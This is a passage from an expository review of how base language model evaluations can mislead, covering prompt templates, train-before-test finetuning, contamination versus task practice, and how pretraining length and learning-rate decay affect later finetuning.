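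Finally, the prompt may be unlike anything in the training data. Testers often put a question inside a template, which is fixed text that gives context and specifies the answer's format. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in which the assistant puts its reasoning and its answer between separate tags. Liu and colleagues found that this template made the Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer but severely hurt the performance of one of the Qwen models.

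### A simple model of the gap

A little arithmetic shows what such failures do to scores. The following model is only an illustration. Let a be a model's accuracy on questions where the format causes no trouble, e the share of questions on which that is so, and c the chance level. If the model is reduced to guessing on all the other questions, then

observed score = e·a + (1 − e)·c

Take a four-option test, so that c = 0.25. Model A has a = 0.80 and e = 0.2, and model B has a = 0.60 and e = 0.6. Then

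A: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.36

B: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.46

B leads by ten points, though A is better at the subject. If finetuning lifts e to 1 for both, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.60, and the order has reversed without either model learning anything about the subject. Rearranging the formula shows when this can happen:

observed score − c = e·(a − c)

The test before finetuning ranks models by their ability multiplied by e, a factor for how well they handle the test's format. The ranking is correct if e is above zero and the same for every model, even if it is small, but it can be wrong if e differs between models.

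But a small e causes trouble even when every model shares it, because it shrinks the differences between scores. At e = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points becomes an observed difference of 2, hardly more than the 1.7-point range over which Heineman and colleagues saw ARC-Challenge accuracy vary between neighbouring checkpoints. This is a floor effect, in which all the scores are close to chance and their order is mostly noise. When e is zero, the score equals c whatever a is. The score also equals c when the format is clear and the model knows nothing, so a score at the floor doesn't show whether a model can't do the task or can't be tested this way. This ambiguity applies to the masked models that scored near chance in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

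A better prompt raises e, but it doesn't help a model that lacks the ability. This may be why Luan and colleagues' method did not make their two small models' scores steadier on Minerva Math, a set of hard quantitative problems. Tau between training steps and score fell from 0.26 to 0.09 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.20 for the larger. Luan and colleagues suggest that the problems were too difficult for models of that size.

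The formula simplifies how models fail. A model may handle the format better on easy questions, so a and e are not independent, and a model that always answers A can score below chance on a test whose correct answers are unevenly distributed. When the model has to write out its answer, c is close to zero and the formula becomes e·a, so the score is near zero if the model can rarely handle the format.

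### How far a prompt can move a score

Liu and colleagues found almost exactly this case. They tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on five sets of competition and university mathematics problems, varying only the prompt. They always took the model's most probable next token and allowed up to 3,000 tokens.

| Prompt | 1.5B, average | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
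| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

With the R1 template, the larger model solved almost nothing and scored lower than the smaller one, though it scored higher with the other three prompts. If we use the scores for the bare question as a and set c to zero, e for the R1 template is about 0.24 for the smaller model and zero for the larger. A tester who knew only the first row would have concluded that the 7-billion-parameter model had no mathematical ability.

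Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt most like their training data. This hypothesis is plausible because the developers are known to have used question-and-answer data from a chat model in pretraining. No single prompt was fair to all the base models. The template that badly hurt the performance of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the one that worked best for getting Llama and DeepSeek to answer.

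Luan and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with six base models, five mathematics tests and one test of multi-step logic. In their instruction prompt, they told the model that it was an expert and asked it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Their plain layout had only the labels "Problem:" and "Solution:". They tried both with and without worked examples.

| Base model | Instruction only | Instruction and examples | Plain layout only | Plain layout and examples |
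|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

The elicitation gap under the instruction prompt is therefore at least 43 points for Llama-3.1-70B and at least 2 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Comparing the two families by the first column puts the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 38 points ahead of a Llama model ten times its size, but in the last column that lead is 6 points.

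The six averages, however, are in the same order in the first column as in the last. So early evaluations can greatly underestimate what models can do and still rank them correctly. The orders could easily have differed, since the two Llama and two Gemma models lie within three points of each other in the first column, and the order does change in the middle columns. With the plain layout alone, three of the fifteen pairs of models are ordered differently than in the last column, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6.

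### Better prompts and the later order

A developer cares more about whether the base models' scores agree with those of the finished models. Luan and colleagues computed tau between the scores of six Llama base models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and those of Meta's instruction-tuned version of each. Tau averaged 0.41 over the six tests when they gave the base models the instruction prompt, and 0.78 when they used the plain layout and worked examples. The share of model pairs that both sets of scores ranked in the same order rose from about 71% to 89%.

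Those models differ enormously in size, so only quite a bad test would rank them in the wrong order. Very similar models are harder to rank, and a developer choosing between checkpoints or training corpora is usually comparing models like these. Luan and colleagues repeated the exercise with sixteen of their own checkpoints, all finetuned on identical data. The better prompt raised average tau from 0.07 to 0.26, though tau fell on one of the six tests. Even with that prompt, only about 63% of pairs agreed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise, because the models are so similar. But if a poor prompt were the main reason for reversals, the better prompt should have raised agreement more.

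### Gains measured from too low a start

Underestimating a model's score before training makes the gain from training look larger than it is. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven much-discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and compared the scores reported for the starting models with those in Qwen's official releases or standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting score was far too low. In quite a few, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low starting scores to ordinary evaluation settings: the answer format, the software that extracts the answer, the sampling temperature, the limit on output length and the lack of worked examples.

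*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, when it was trained with random rewards. It gained 28.8 points with correct rewards. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 50.6 on MATH500 with the Qwen-Math template and 69.0 with no template, a difference of 18.4 points without any training. It is therefore a serious possibility, though not proven, that the training in *Spurious Rewards* only repaired the format.

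The criticism is weakened by the fact that Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not test each model before and after training under one procedure. A better procedure might also have raised the scores after training, leaving the gains intact. They also admit that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model without worked examples to an untrained model with them, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

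Liu and colleagues held the procedure fixed. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning under three prompts, and with a suitable set of questions all three runs ended at about 40% accuracy. That was a gain of about 32 points with the R1 template, which started at 7.9%, but only about 7 points with the bare question, which started at 33.1%. They think the template destroyed the ability and training then rebuilt it. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on about 8,000 grade-school problems nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests, which would be odd if the model had been learning new mathematics from those problems.

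### Improvement that stays out of sight

Prompting does not always reveal a base model's abilities. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) tested checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a small open model, with four worked examples each, before and after finetuning. On some datasets, such as the commonsense test HellaSwag, the base model improved during pretraining and finetuning brought no further gain. On others, including MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, and changing the number of examples made no difference. Yet after finetuning on MNLI, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, and the benefit kept growing until around step 424,000 of pretraining.

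In the terms of the simple model, a rose while e stayed near zero, so the base scores showed no improvement over 400,000 steps of training. Sun and Dredze acknowledge that this evidence comes from checkpoints of a single small model. Newer base models that were trained on instruction data in midtraining may not have such gaps between ability and score. Finetuning can also create new gaps. Models that Sun and Dredze finetuned on a classification task lost an average of 61% of their score on text-generation tasks.

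In larger models, worked examples seem to bring out much of the same ability as instruction finetuning. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama-2 and Mistral base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They compared each tuned model, prompted without examples, to its base model, prompted with examples. The two models' scores were significantly correlated across tasks. Without examples, the base models scored close to random guessing. The researchers also trained models to write their own worked examples and gave those examples to the base model, whose scores followed the same pattern.

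Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits which tasks an instruction-tuned model can solve, and that the tasks in the finetuning data also have some influence. The correlation between base models' few-shot scores and tuned models' scores is weaker support for this than it may seem, since tasks that are easy for one language model tend to be easy for another, and that alone would produce some agreement. The correlation is also measured across tasks within a model, so it doesn't show whether few-shot scores rank different models correctly. The researchers warn against comparing the raw scores, because the tuned models have seen far more examples than fit into a prompt.

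The gap between base and post-trained models may be smallest for concepts on which larger models also stop improving early. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how well one model can convey a concept to another. The first model labels texts according to a prompt, for instance whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second sees only the labelled texts and has to reconstruct the prompt. The score, called recovery, measures how well the reconstructed prompt reproduces the first model's labels on new texts. They ran base models and their post-trained versions on the same prompts. The post-trained models' recovery was higher by 0.036 for concepts that current models already convey well and by 0.034 for concepts on which larger models keep improving, but by only 0.008 for concepts on which recovery levels off early with size, such as those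 that depend on a community's in-jokes.

Post-training therefore helped least where the base models seemed to be stuck, as one would expect if some low scores reflect a real limit. The base and post-trained models received the same prompts, but the Qwen results show that a shared prompt can suit one model and severely lower another's score, so prompt format may explain part of even these differences.

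### Does a better prompt reveal ability or supply it?

A higher score on a prompt with worked examples may not show that the model had a hidden ability, because the examples also supply information about what kind of reasoning the problem needs, how long a solution should be and what a typical answer looks like. In the extreme case, a prompt that contained the answer would raise any score to 100% without revealing any ability. Perhaps Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 6.5 to 49.2 because the prompt Luan and colleagues used gave it information it lacked.

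One of their own checks makes the objection harder to dismiss. They had GPT-4o regrade Llama-3.1-8B's answers without regard to format. On CMath, a set of Chinese primary-school problems, the instruction prompt's score rose only from 20.6 to 22.7, while the plain layout with examples had scored 53.4. So the instruction prompt scored low mostly because the model did not produce correct answers under it, rather than because the grading software missed them.

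Still, help cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the largest improvements came from prompts that contained less. Liu and colleagues got their best scores by removing the template, and the bare question beat four worked examples by 14 points on the larger model. For Llama-3.1-70B, switching from the instruction to the plain layout, with no examples in either, accounted for 19 of the 43 points. Worked examples also helped much less when combined with the instruction. They brought that model only to 12.9 and lowered Qwen2.5-72B from 58.5 to 36.0. If the examples worked mainly by teaching mathematics, the labels around them should not matter so much.

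The other 24 points for Llama-3.1-70B could be either. A few solved problems are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic it lacks, but they may well suggest a method it would not have found unprompted. The distinction hardly matters to someone who will use the model with examples anyway, and the definition of capability allows for this by requiring the effort to be stated. Comparisons between models should at least give each model the same help.

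Some testers try to limit the help to format. Erkan, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, recommends brief soft-prompt tuning, in which the tester trains a short sequence of input vectors placed before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Testers hope that such a small intervention will convey how to answer and little else.

With more finetuning, it becomes impossible to tell from scores alone whether a model already had an ability or learned it during finetuning. Sun and Dredze finetuned their checkpoints on 6,000 examples per task, which is plenty to learn from. If a later checkpoint scores higher after finetuning, it may already have had more of the ability, or it may only have learned the task faster.

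## Models that were prepared unequally for the test

Finetuning can make a comparison between models fairer, even when it may be teaching an ability rather than revealing it. If one model's pretraining data included material like the test and another's did not, training both on the same examples before the test evens out their preparation. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen have used finetuning this way on more than a hundred models, and they conclude that differences in preparation explain much of the gap between base models on common benchmarks.

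### Practice and leakage

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" for any practice that applies knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. Some of these practices are explicit, such as putting instruction data into pretraining (Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo) or rewriting some of the pretraining data to look more like question answering (StableLM 2). Gemma and Llama 3's developers did it indirectly when they chose their mixtures of training text by testing many candidates on benchmarks, which favours text that resembles the benchmarks even if no one intends it.

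Training on the test task differs from leakage, also called contamination, in which the test questions get into the training data and the model can recall the answers. Researchers agree that leakage invalidates the score. A model that has trained on the test task has practised on other questions of the same kind, for instance by choosing a letter from four options many thousands of times, and it really is better at such questions. Its score misleads only when someone takes it as a measure of what the model knows, or compares it with the score of a model that had no practice.

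In the simple model of the elicitation gap, e is the factor for how well a model handles the test's format. Practice raises e, and giving every model the same practice is a way to equalise it across models.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They estimated each model's pretraining compute C as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted this equation to the scores:

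accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r + error

Here r is the chance level, c is the point on the log-compute scale below which models only guess, and α is the rate of improvement above it. N is 1 for models newer than November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. The researchers chose that date because developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining around then. Moving the date two months in either direction made little difference.

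The newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. To test whether better text or better training methods could explain this lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues finetuned all 56 models. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more than the newer ones, often rising ten points or more from chance-level scores.

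Finetuning removed the difference between newer and older models of equal compute, but it did not make all models alike. After finetuning, the equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% on GSM8K, so models with more compute still did better.

The researchers also produced the gap on purpose. They finetuned copies of the older models for one pass over the same data, and these copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. After the researchers finetuned both groups, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test. So the method can remove an advantage known to come from practice.

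It is less certain that practice explains all of the newer models' lead. In a separate causal analysis, the estimated advantage left after finetuning was 0.0 points on GSM8K, but the standard error was 3.2, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of about six points. The MMLU estimate was more precise, with a standard error of 0.9. The date is also a rough stand-in for practice. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split the models by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese led the mostly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and finetuning removed that lead too.

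Finetuning greatly changed how the model families compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia at any given amount of compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance, so it was unclear whether making Pythia larger helped. After finetuning, the three families followed nearly the same curve, which showed that Pythia had been improving with size. Among models from before November 2023, MMLU scores without finetuning rose above chance only at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version. After finetuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the 410-million-parameter version.

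### The same questions in another format

The newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions, which suggests that it did not come from leaked test questions whose effect finetuning then masked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions and changed only the format. Under the cloze method, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 points on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. With lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, they led by 6.8 points in the lettered version and 0.8 in the cloze version.

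If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats. A model might have memorised MMLU's answers with their letters, but this is less likely for ARC and HellaSwag, which testers usually ran as cloze tests. The newer models seem mainly to have been better at answering lettered questions. Finetuning on the MMLU practice set also removed most of the gap on the lettered versions of ARC and HellaSwag, so the practice questions did not have to come from the benchmark being tested.

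The table shows how far the newer models led before finetuning and how much difference remained afterwards. The last five rows are harder benchmarks. For these, the researchers reused the models they had already finetuned on multiple-choice questions or mathematics.

| Test | Lead before (points) | Difference after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered | 12.0 | 1.4 |
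| HellaSwag, lettered | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BigBench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

GPQA provides the best evidence against leakage in this group. Its creators restrict access to the questions, yet newer models still led on it before finetuning, and that lead vanished afterward. The exceptions were MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, where newer models kept a statistically significant lead after finetuning. The practice questions may have prepared models poorly for MMLU-Pro, because most had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, finetuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. Newer models may also know a little more or reason a little better, which would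 be more likely to show on harder tests.

### The same preparation for 61 models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this correction into a general method: give every model the same finetuning on a benchmark's own training data before testing it. They applied it to 61 models from six families (37 base and 24 instruction-tuned) on 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine.

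They finetuned each model for each benchmark with five passes over at most 50,000 examples, tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This gave 61 × 24 = 1,464 finetuned models. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When finetuning didn't improve a model's score, they kept the original score. All tests were zero-shot.

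They then compared the rankings from different benchmarks. Without finetuning, Kendall's tau between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, which means that a typical pair of benchmarks ranked about 76% of the pairs of models in the same order. With finetuning, tau averaged 0.76, which corresponds to 88%. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest increase was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions to which the model has to write out the answer. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Between the two mathematics tests, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Counting statistically insignificant differences as ties changed the two overall averages only to 0.58 and 0.77.

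Zhang and colleagues also compared task rankings with rankings by perplexity. They collected texts that none of the models could have seen, all written in 2025, from Wikipedia, arXiv and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Tau between the perplexity and task rankings averaged 0.48 when both were measured before finetuning and 0.74 when both were measured after it. They left out the Gemma models because the testing software measured their perplexity incorrectly.

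Perplexity before any finetuning is more useful to a developer, and it takes little compute to measure. Its ranking of base models agreed with the finetuned task rankings at an average tau of 0.78, compared with only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Instruction finetuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity no longer reflects how good the model is. All six families are causal decoders, so the base-model result doesn't show that perplexity can rank models across architectures. In Google's comparison with encoder-decoders, models with nearly equal perplexity scored quite differently on tasks.

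Finally, the researchers put all the scores in a table, with one row per benchmark and one column per model, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the single underlying quantity that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then a second one, and so on. The first component accounted for 70% of the variation before finetuning and 86% afterwards, or 93% for the Qwen models alone. A model's score on this component rises with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining 30% before finetuning may have reflected how well each model had been prepared for each task, rather than differences in the models' abilities.

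### Rankings before and after finetuning

Even if all of this is true, early rankings could be anywhere from useless to quite good. The tau of 0.76 measures agreement between two benchmarks after finetuning, whereas the order claim is about how well a ranking from before finetuning matches the ranking afterwards. The published results do allow some estimates of that match.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that finetuning moved the 56 models in their MMLU ranking by 4.8 places on average and 16 at most. The number of pairs whose order reversed must lie between half the sum of these shifts and the full sum, which is between about 134 and 269 of the 1,540 pairs. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after finetuning must therefore be between 0.65 and 0.83. This is fairly strong agreement, given that many of the models started at chance on the test. The very wide range of model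 sizes contributes to this agreement, as it did for the Llama models that Luan and colleagues ranked.

For NQ-Open, Zhang and colleagues printed the full rankings from before and after finetuning. Counting the pairs gives a tau of about 0.49 across all 61 models and 0.63 across the 37 base models. These values are approximate because the researchers ordered models with statistically indistinguishable scores to match another benchmark as closely as possible. NQ-Open is also close to a worst case, because it agreed least with the other benchmarks. Errors for individual models were large. For example, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 came 50th before finetuning, one place behind a 335-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and 14th after it.

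Unequal preparation can badly distort the rankings of particular models, and even whole families, while leaving most pairs in the same order. How much this matters depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing between two families of similar size could make the same kind of error that finetuning corrected for Qwen and Pythia.

The evidence for train-before-test has similar limits. It comes from 61 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. If the finetuned scores mostly track size and compute, as the first component suggests, rankings from different benchmarks will agree for that reason alone, and the high tau is little evidence of whether the method could order several nearly identical checkpoints. Most tasks were multiple choice, and only NQ-Open and GSM8K required a written answer.

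The choice of benchmarks also matters. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 that had enough training data. They dropped seven that require written answers, mainly because of cost and because small models found them too hard. They dropped another five because more than a fifth of the models, most of them small, did not improve with finetuning. This probably makes the method look better than it is, since rankings near chance are noisy and would have lowered the agreement after finetuning. They also dropped Paws-EN because its ranking before finetuning ran opposite to those of 23 other benchmarks. That exclusion weakens their case, because it makes direct testing look more consistent than it was.

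### Teaching to the test

Train-before-test is open to the complaint that it teaches to the test, like a school that drills every class on past papers before comparing them. Finetuned scores don't reflect how useful a model is without finetuning. If a developer adds instruction data to pretraining and the model answers questions better as a result, its users benefit, and an evaluation that cancels the advantage hides an improvement they care about.

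Other researchers regard the practice as cheating. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberately training on benchmark datasets as leaderboard manipulation. In its formal model, the developer chooses which datasets to train on and how heavily to train on each, at a cost per dataset, while the official test procedure stays the same for everyone.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do so rather than banning it. The researchers think a ban on training on the test task would be just as hopeless, because nobody can reliably detect what a model has trained on, and that the sensible response is to give every model the same preparation. This reduces the advantage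 of earlier training only if practice has diminishing returns and the extra finetuning continues until more practice barely helps, which they state as an assumption. The gaps between models on MMLU and GSM8K nearly disappeared after this finetuning, which supports the assumption for those two tests.

Model rankings became more alike across benchmarks after finetuning. If finetuning had produced narrow skills, different models might have been best at different benchmarks. The perplexity result is stronger evidence on this point, because the researchers measured perplexity on ordinary text before any finetuning, and the resulting ranking still agreed well with the ranking after finetuning.

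The complaint about users is much weaker if the method does not replace ordinary testing. A 2025 version of *Train-before-Test* recommended making the method a default part of benchmarking. The abstract for the 2026 conference calls it a "complementary lens" and leaves direct evaluation to determine whether a model is ready for use. That seems right, because anyone deploying a model unchanged should test it that way, while the finetuned score is more relevant to those who plan to finetune.

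### Which preparation?

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, object that the result of preparing models equally depends on the data used to prepare them. They finetuned one small Qwen mathematics model on about 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Many benchmarks also have no training set, and the one that comes with MMLU consists largely of reading-comprehension questions.

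Their alternative first uses reinforcement learning on a single solved example to teach the model the form of the task. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, so it never uses the benchmark's correct answers. Because this method trains on the test questions, Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half. Models did almost equally well on both halves. Using a different solved example changed accuracy by less than one point.

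The method partly replicates the earlier result. Across models from five families, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The method also changed which models looked best at clinical diagnosis, where training raised the smallest Gemma model's score from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. It is also faster than supervised finetuning. For one small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as plain testing, while supervised finetuning took 32 times as long. But majority voting doesn't suit tasks such as programming, where correct answers can look very different. The first step can also be essential, because one model trained without it learned to give appendicitis as its diagnosis in 99.93% of cases.

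Wang and Heckel go further than the Tübingen researchers when they compare base models with versions finetuned for reasoning. In published results, finetuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models received the same reinforcement learning, the lead almost vanished for every version except one, which had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model and stayed ahead.

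They take this as a sign that many reported gains in reasoning only reflected familiarity with the task. But the published scores come from different test procedures, and changing the prompt alone can move this base model's score by tens of points. A more basic problem is that the base models caught up after the same general kind of training that many of the finetuned versions had already had, and that training may have taught them the same things.

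## Base models that learn unequally from finetuning

Giving every model the same finetuning evens out their practice, but models can still respond to that finetuning very differently. Plasticity is how much a base model improves on a task from a given amount of further training. Forgetting is the loss, during that training, of something the model could do before. On any set of tests,

later score = early score + gain from finetuning − forgetting

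Unequal forgetting can reverse an order just as unequal gains can. Suppose model A scores 50 before finetuning and model B scores 47. Both gain 12 points, but A also forgets 6 points' worth of what it could do and B only 1, so A ends on 56 and B on 58. With both terms, B overtakes A when

(B's gain − A's gain) + (A's forgetting − B's forgetting) > A's early lead

A single test shows only the net effect of what a model gains and forgets during finetuning, so researchers usually measure gains on the finetuning task and measure forgetting with unrelated tests or by checking how well the model still predicts its pretraining text. Some of the gain may be ability that the model already had but that the test before finetuning failed to bring out.

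Wang and colleagues found that models with different architectures and objectives gain unequally from finetuning. Models of the same design can also gain unequally, depending on how long developers pretrain them and on settings normally chosen to produce the best base model.

### Longer pretraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and finetuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, separately for every checkpoint. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after finetuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one at 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. Overall,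 it performed at the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens.

After finetuning to answer questions about images, the same checkpoints scored higher on the image tasks the longer they had been pretrained, but lower on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Longer pretraining had increased both how much finetuning improved the image scores and how much it made the models forget.

Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining" and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to any change in their weights as pretraining continues. To test the idea without finetuning, they added random noise to the weights of small models and measured perplexity on C4, the web text on which the models had trained. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more the longer a model had trained. In a made-up example, if a model's perplexity is 30, 26, 24 and 23 at four successive lengths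 of pretraining, and noise adds 1, 2, 3 and 6, the perplexity with noise is 31, 28, 27 and 29. It falls while the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, and then rises, which gives a U-shaped curve. With more noise, the rise starts earlier in pretraining.

Springer and colleagues also derive the turning point for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one after another, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ², but noise now disturbs that feature too, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error (d is the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise). In the simplest case the error with noise therefore changes by

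(2dγ² − σ) · σ

With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the error by 0.15, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Later features are weaker, so past some point each new one adds more error through fragility than it removes by improving accuracy.

The small models had 15 to 90 million parameters and 4 to 128 billion tokens of pretraining. With a fixed learning rate for finetuning, they showed the same U-shaped curve as with noise. Tuning the rate for each model removed some of the damage. The models with the most pretraining still ended up worse at the finetuning task on two of six tasks, and worse at predicting C4 on four. According to Springer and colleagues, the outcome depends on how fast the best finetuning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, finetuning changes the weights less, which offsets the greater fragility that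 comes with longer pretraining.

The effect did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. This is limited evidence against the effect, because the model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to get worse at around 2,500. If this ratio determines when the effect appears, which nobody has established, the larger model would reach the same point at more than 17 trillion tokens. A more serious problem is that the public OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoints had both seen more text and trained at lower rates.

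### Curvature and the falling learning rate

Three of the same researchers took part in a follow-up, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, which gives the sensitivity a more exact form. At the end of pretraining the weights lie near the bottom of a valley in the pretraining loss, where the slope is close to zero. Moving them by a small amount Δ therefore raises the loss by roughly

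forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Moving twice as far causes four times the forgetting, and so does moving the same distance in a valley four times as sharply curved. When finetuning took large steps, the formula usually overestimated the damage, so it works better as a rough ceiling than as a forecast.

The curvature where the weights settle depends on the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate late in pretraining, because smaller steps let the weights settle where the loss is lower. Work on simpler networks suggests that training at rate η cannot stay where the curvature is above about 2/η, because each step would overshoot the bottom of the valley. If the rate falls tenfold, this limit rises tenfold, and the weights can settle into much narrower valleys.

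Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, causes overtraining. They estimated sharpness, or curvature, at checkpoints of five open models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay phase. Their sharpness was flat while the rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after finetuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation.

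Research on quantization provides similar evidence. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, which changes them without any finetuning. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that the damage from quantization rises abruptly as the learning rate decays, regardless of the amount of training data. It attributes earlier findings that more data makes models fragile mostly to the learning-rate settings in those experiments.

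Learning-rate decay explains the public OLMo-1B checkpoints well, but it explains the small controlled runs less easily. In those runs, Springer and colleagues decayed every model's learning rate to zero, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. However, a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so these runs cannot separate the effect of decay from the effect of more tokens. More tokens need not make a model worse after finetuning. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. More pretraining kept improving these models' performance after finetuning, at token budgets where the ordinary models were getting worse.

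### Pretraining without decay

If learning rate decay makes models fragile, leaving it out should give a worse base model but a better finetuned one. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They compared a constant learning rate with several common schedules that lower the rate to a tenth of its peak or to zero. They finetuned every model on Tulu 3, a large mixture of instructions, trying learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001 for each. The table shows the constant-rate model's average score, in points, minus that of the best decaying schedule at the same stage.

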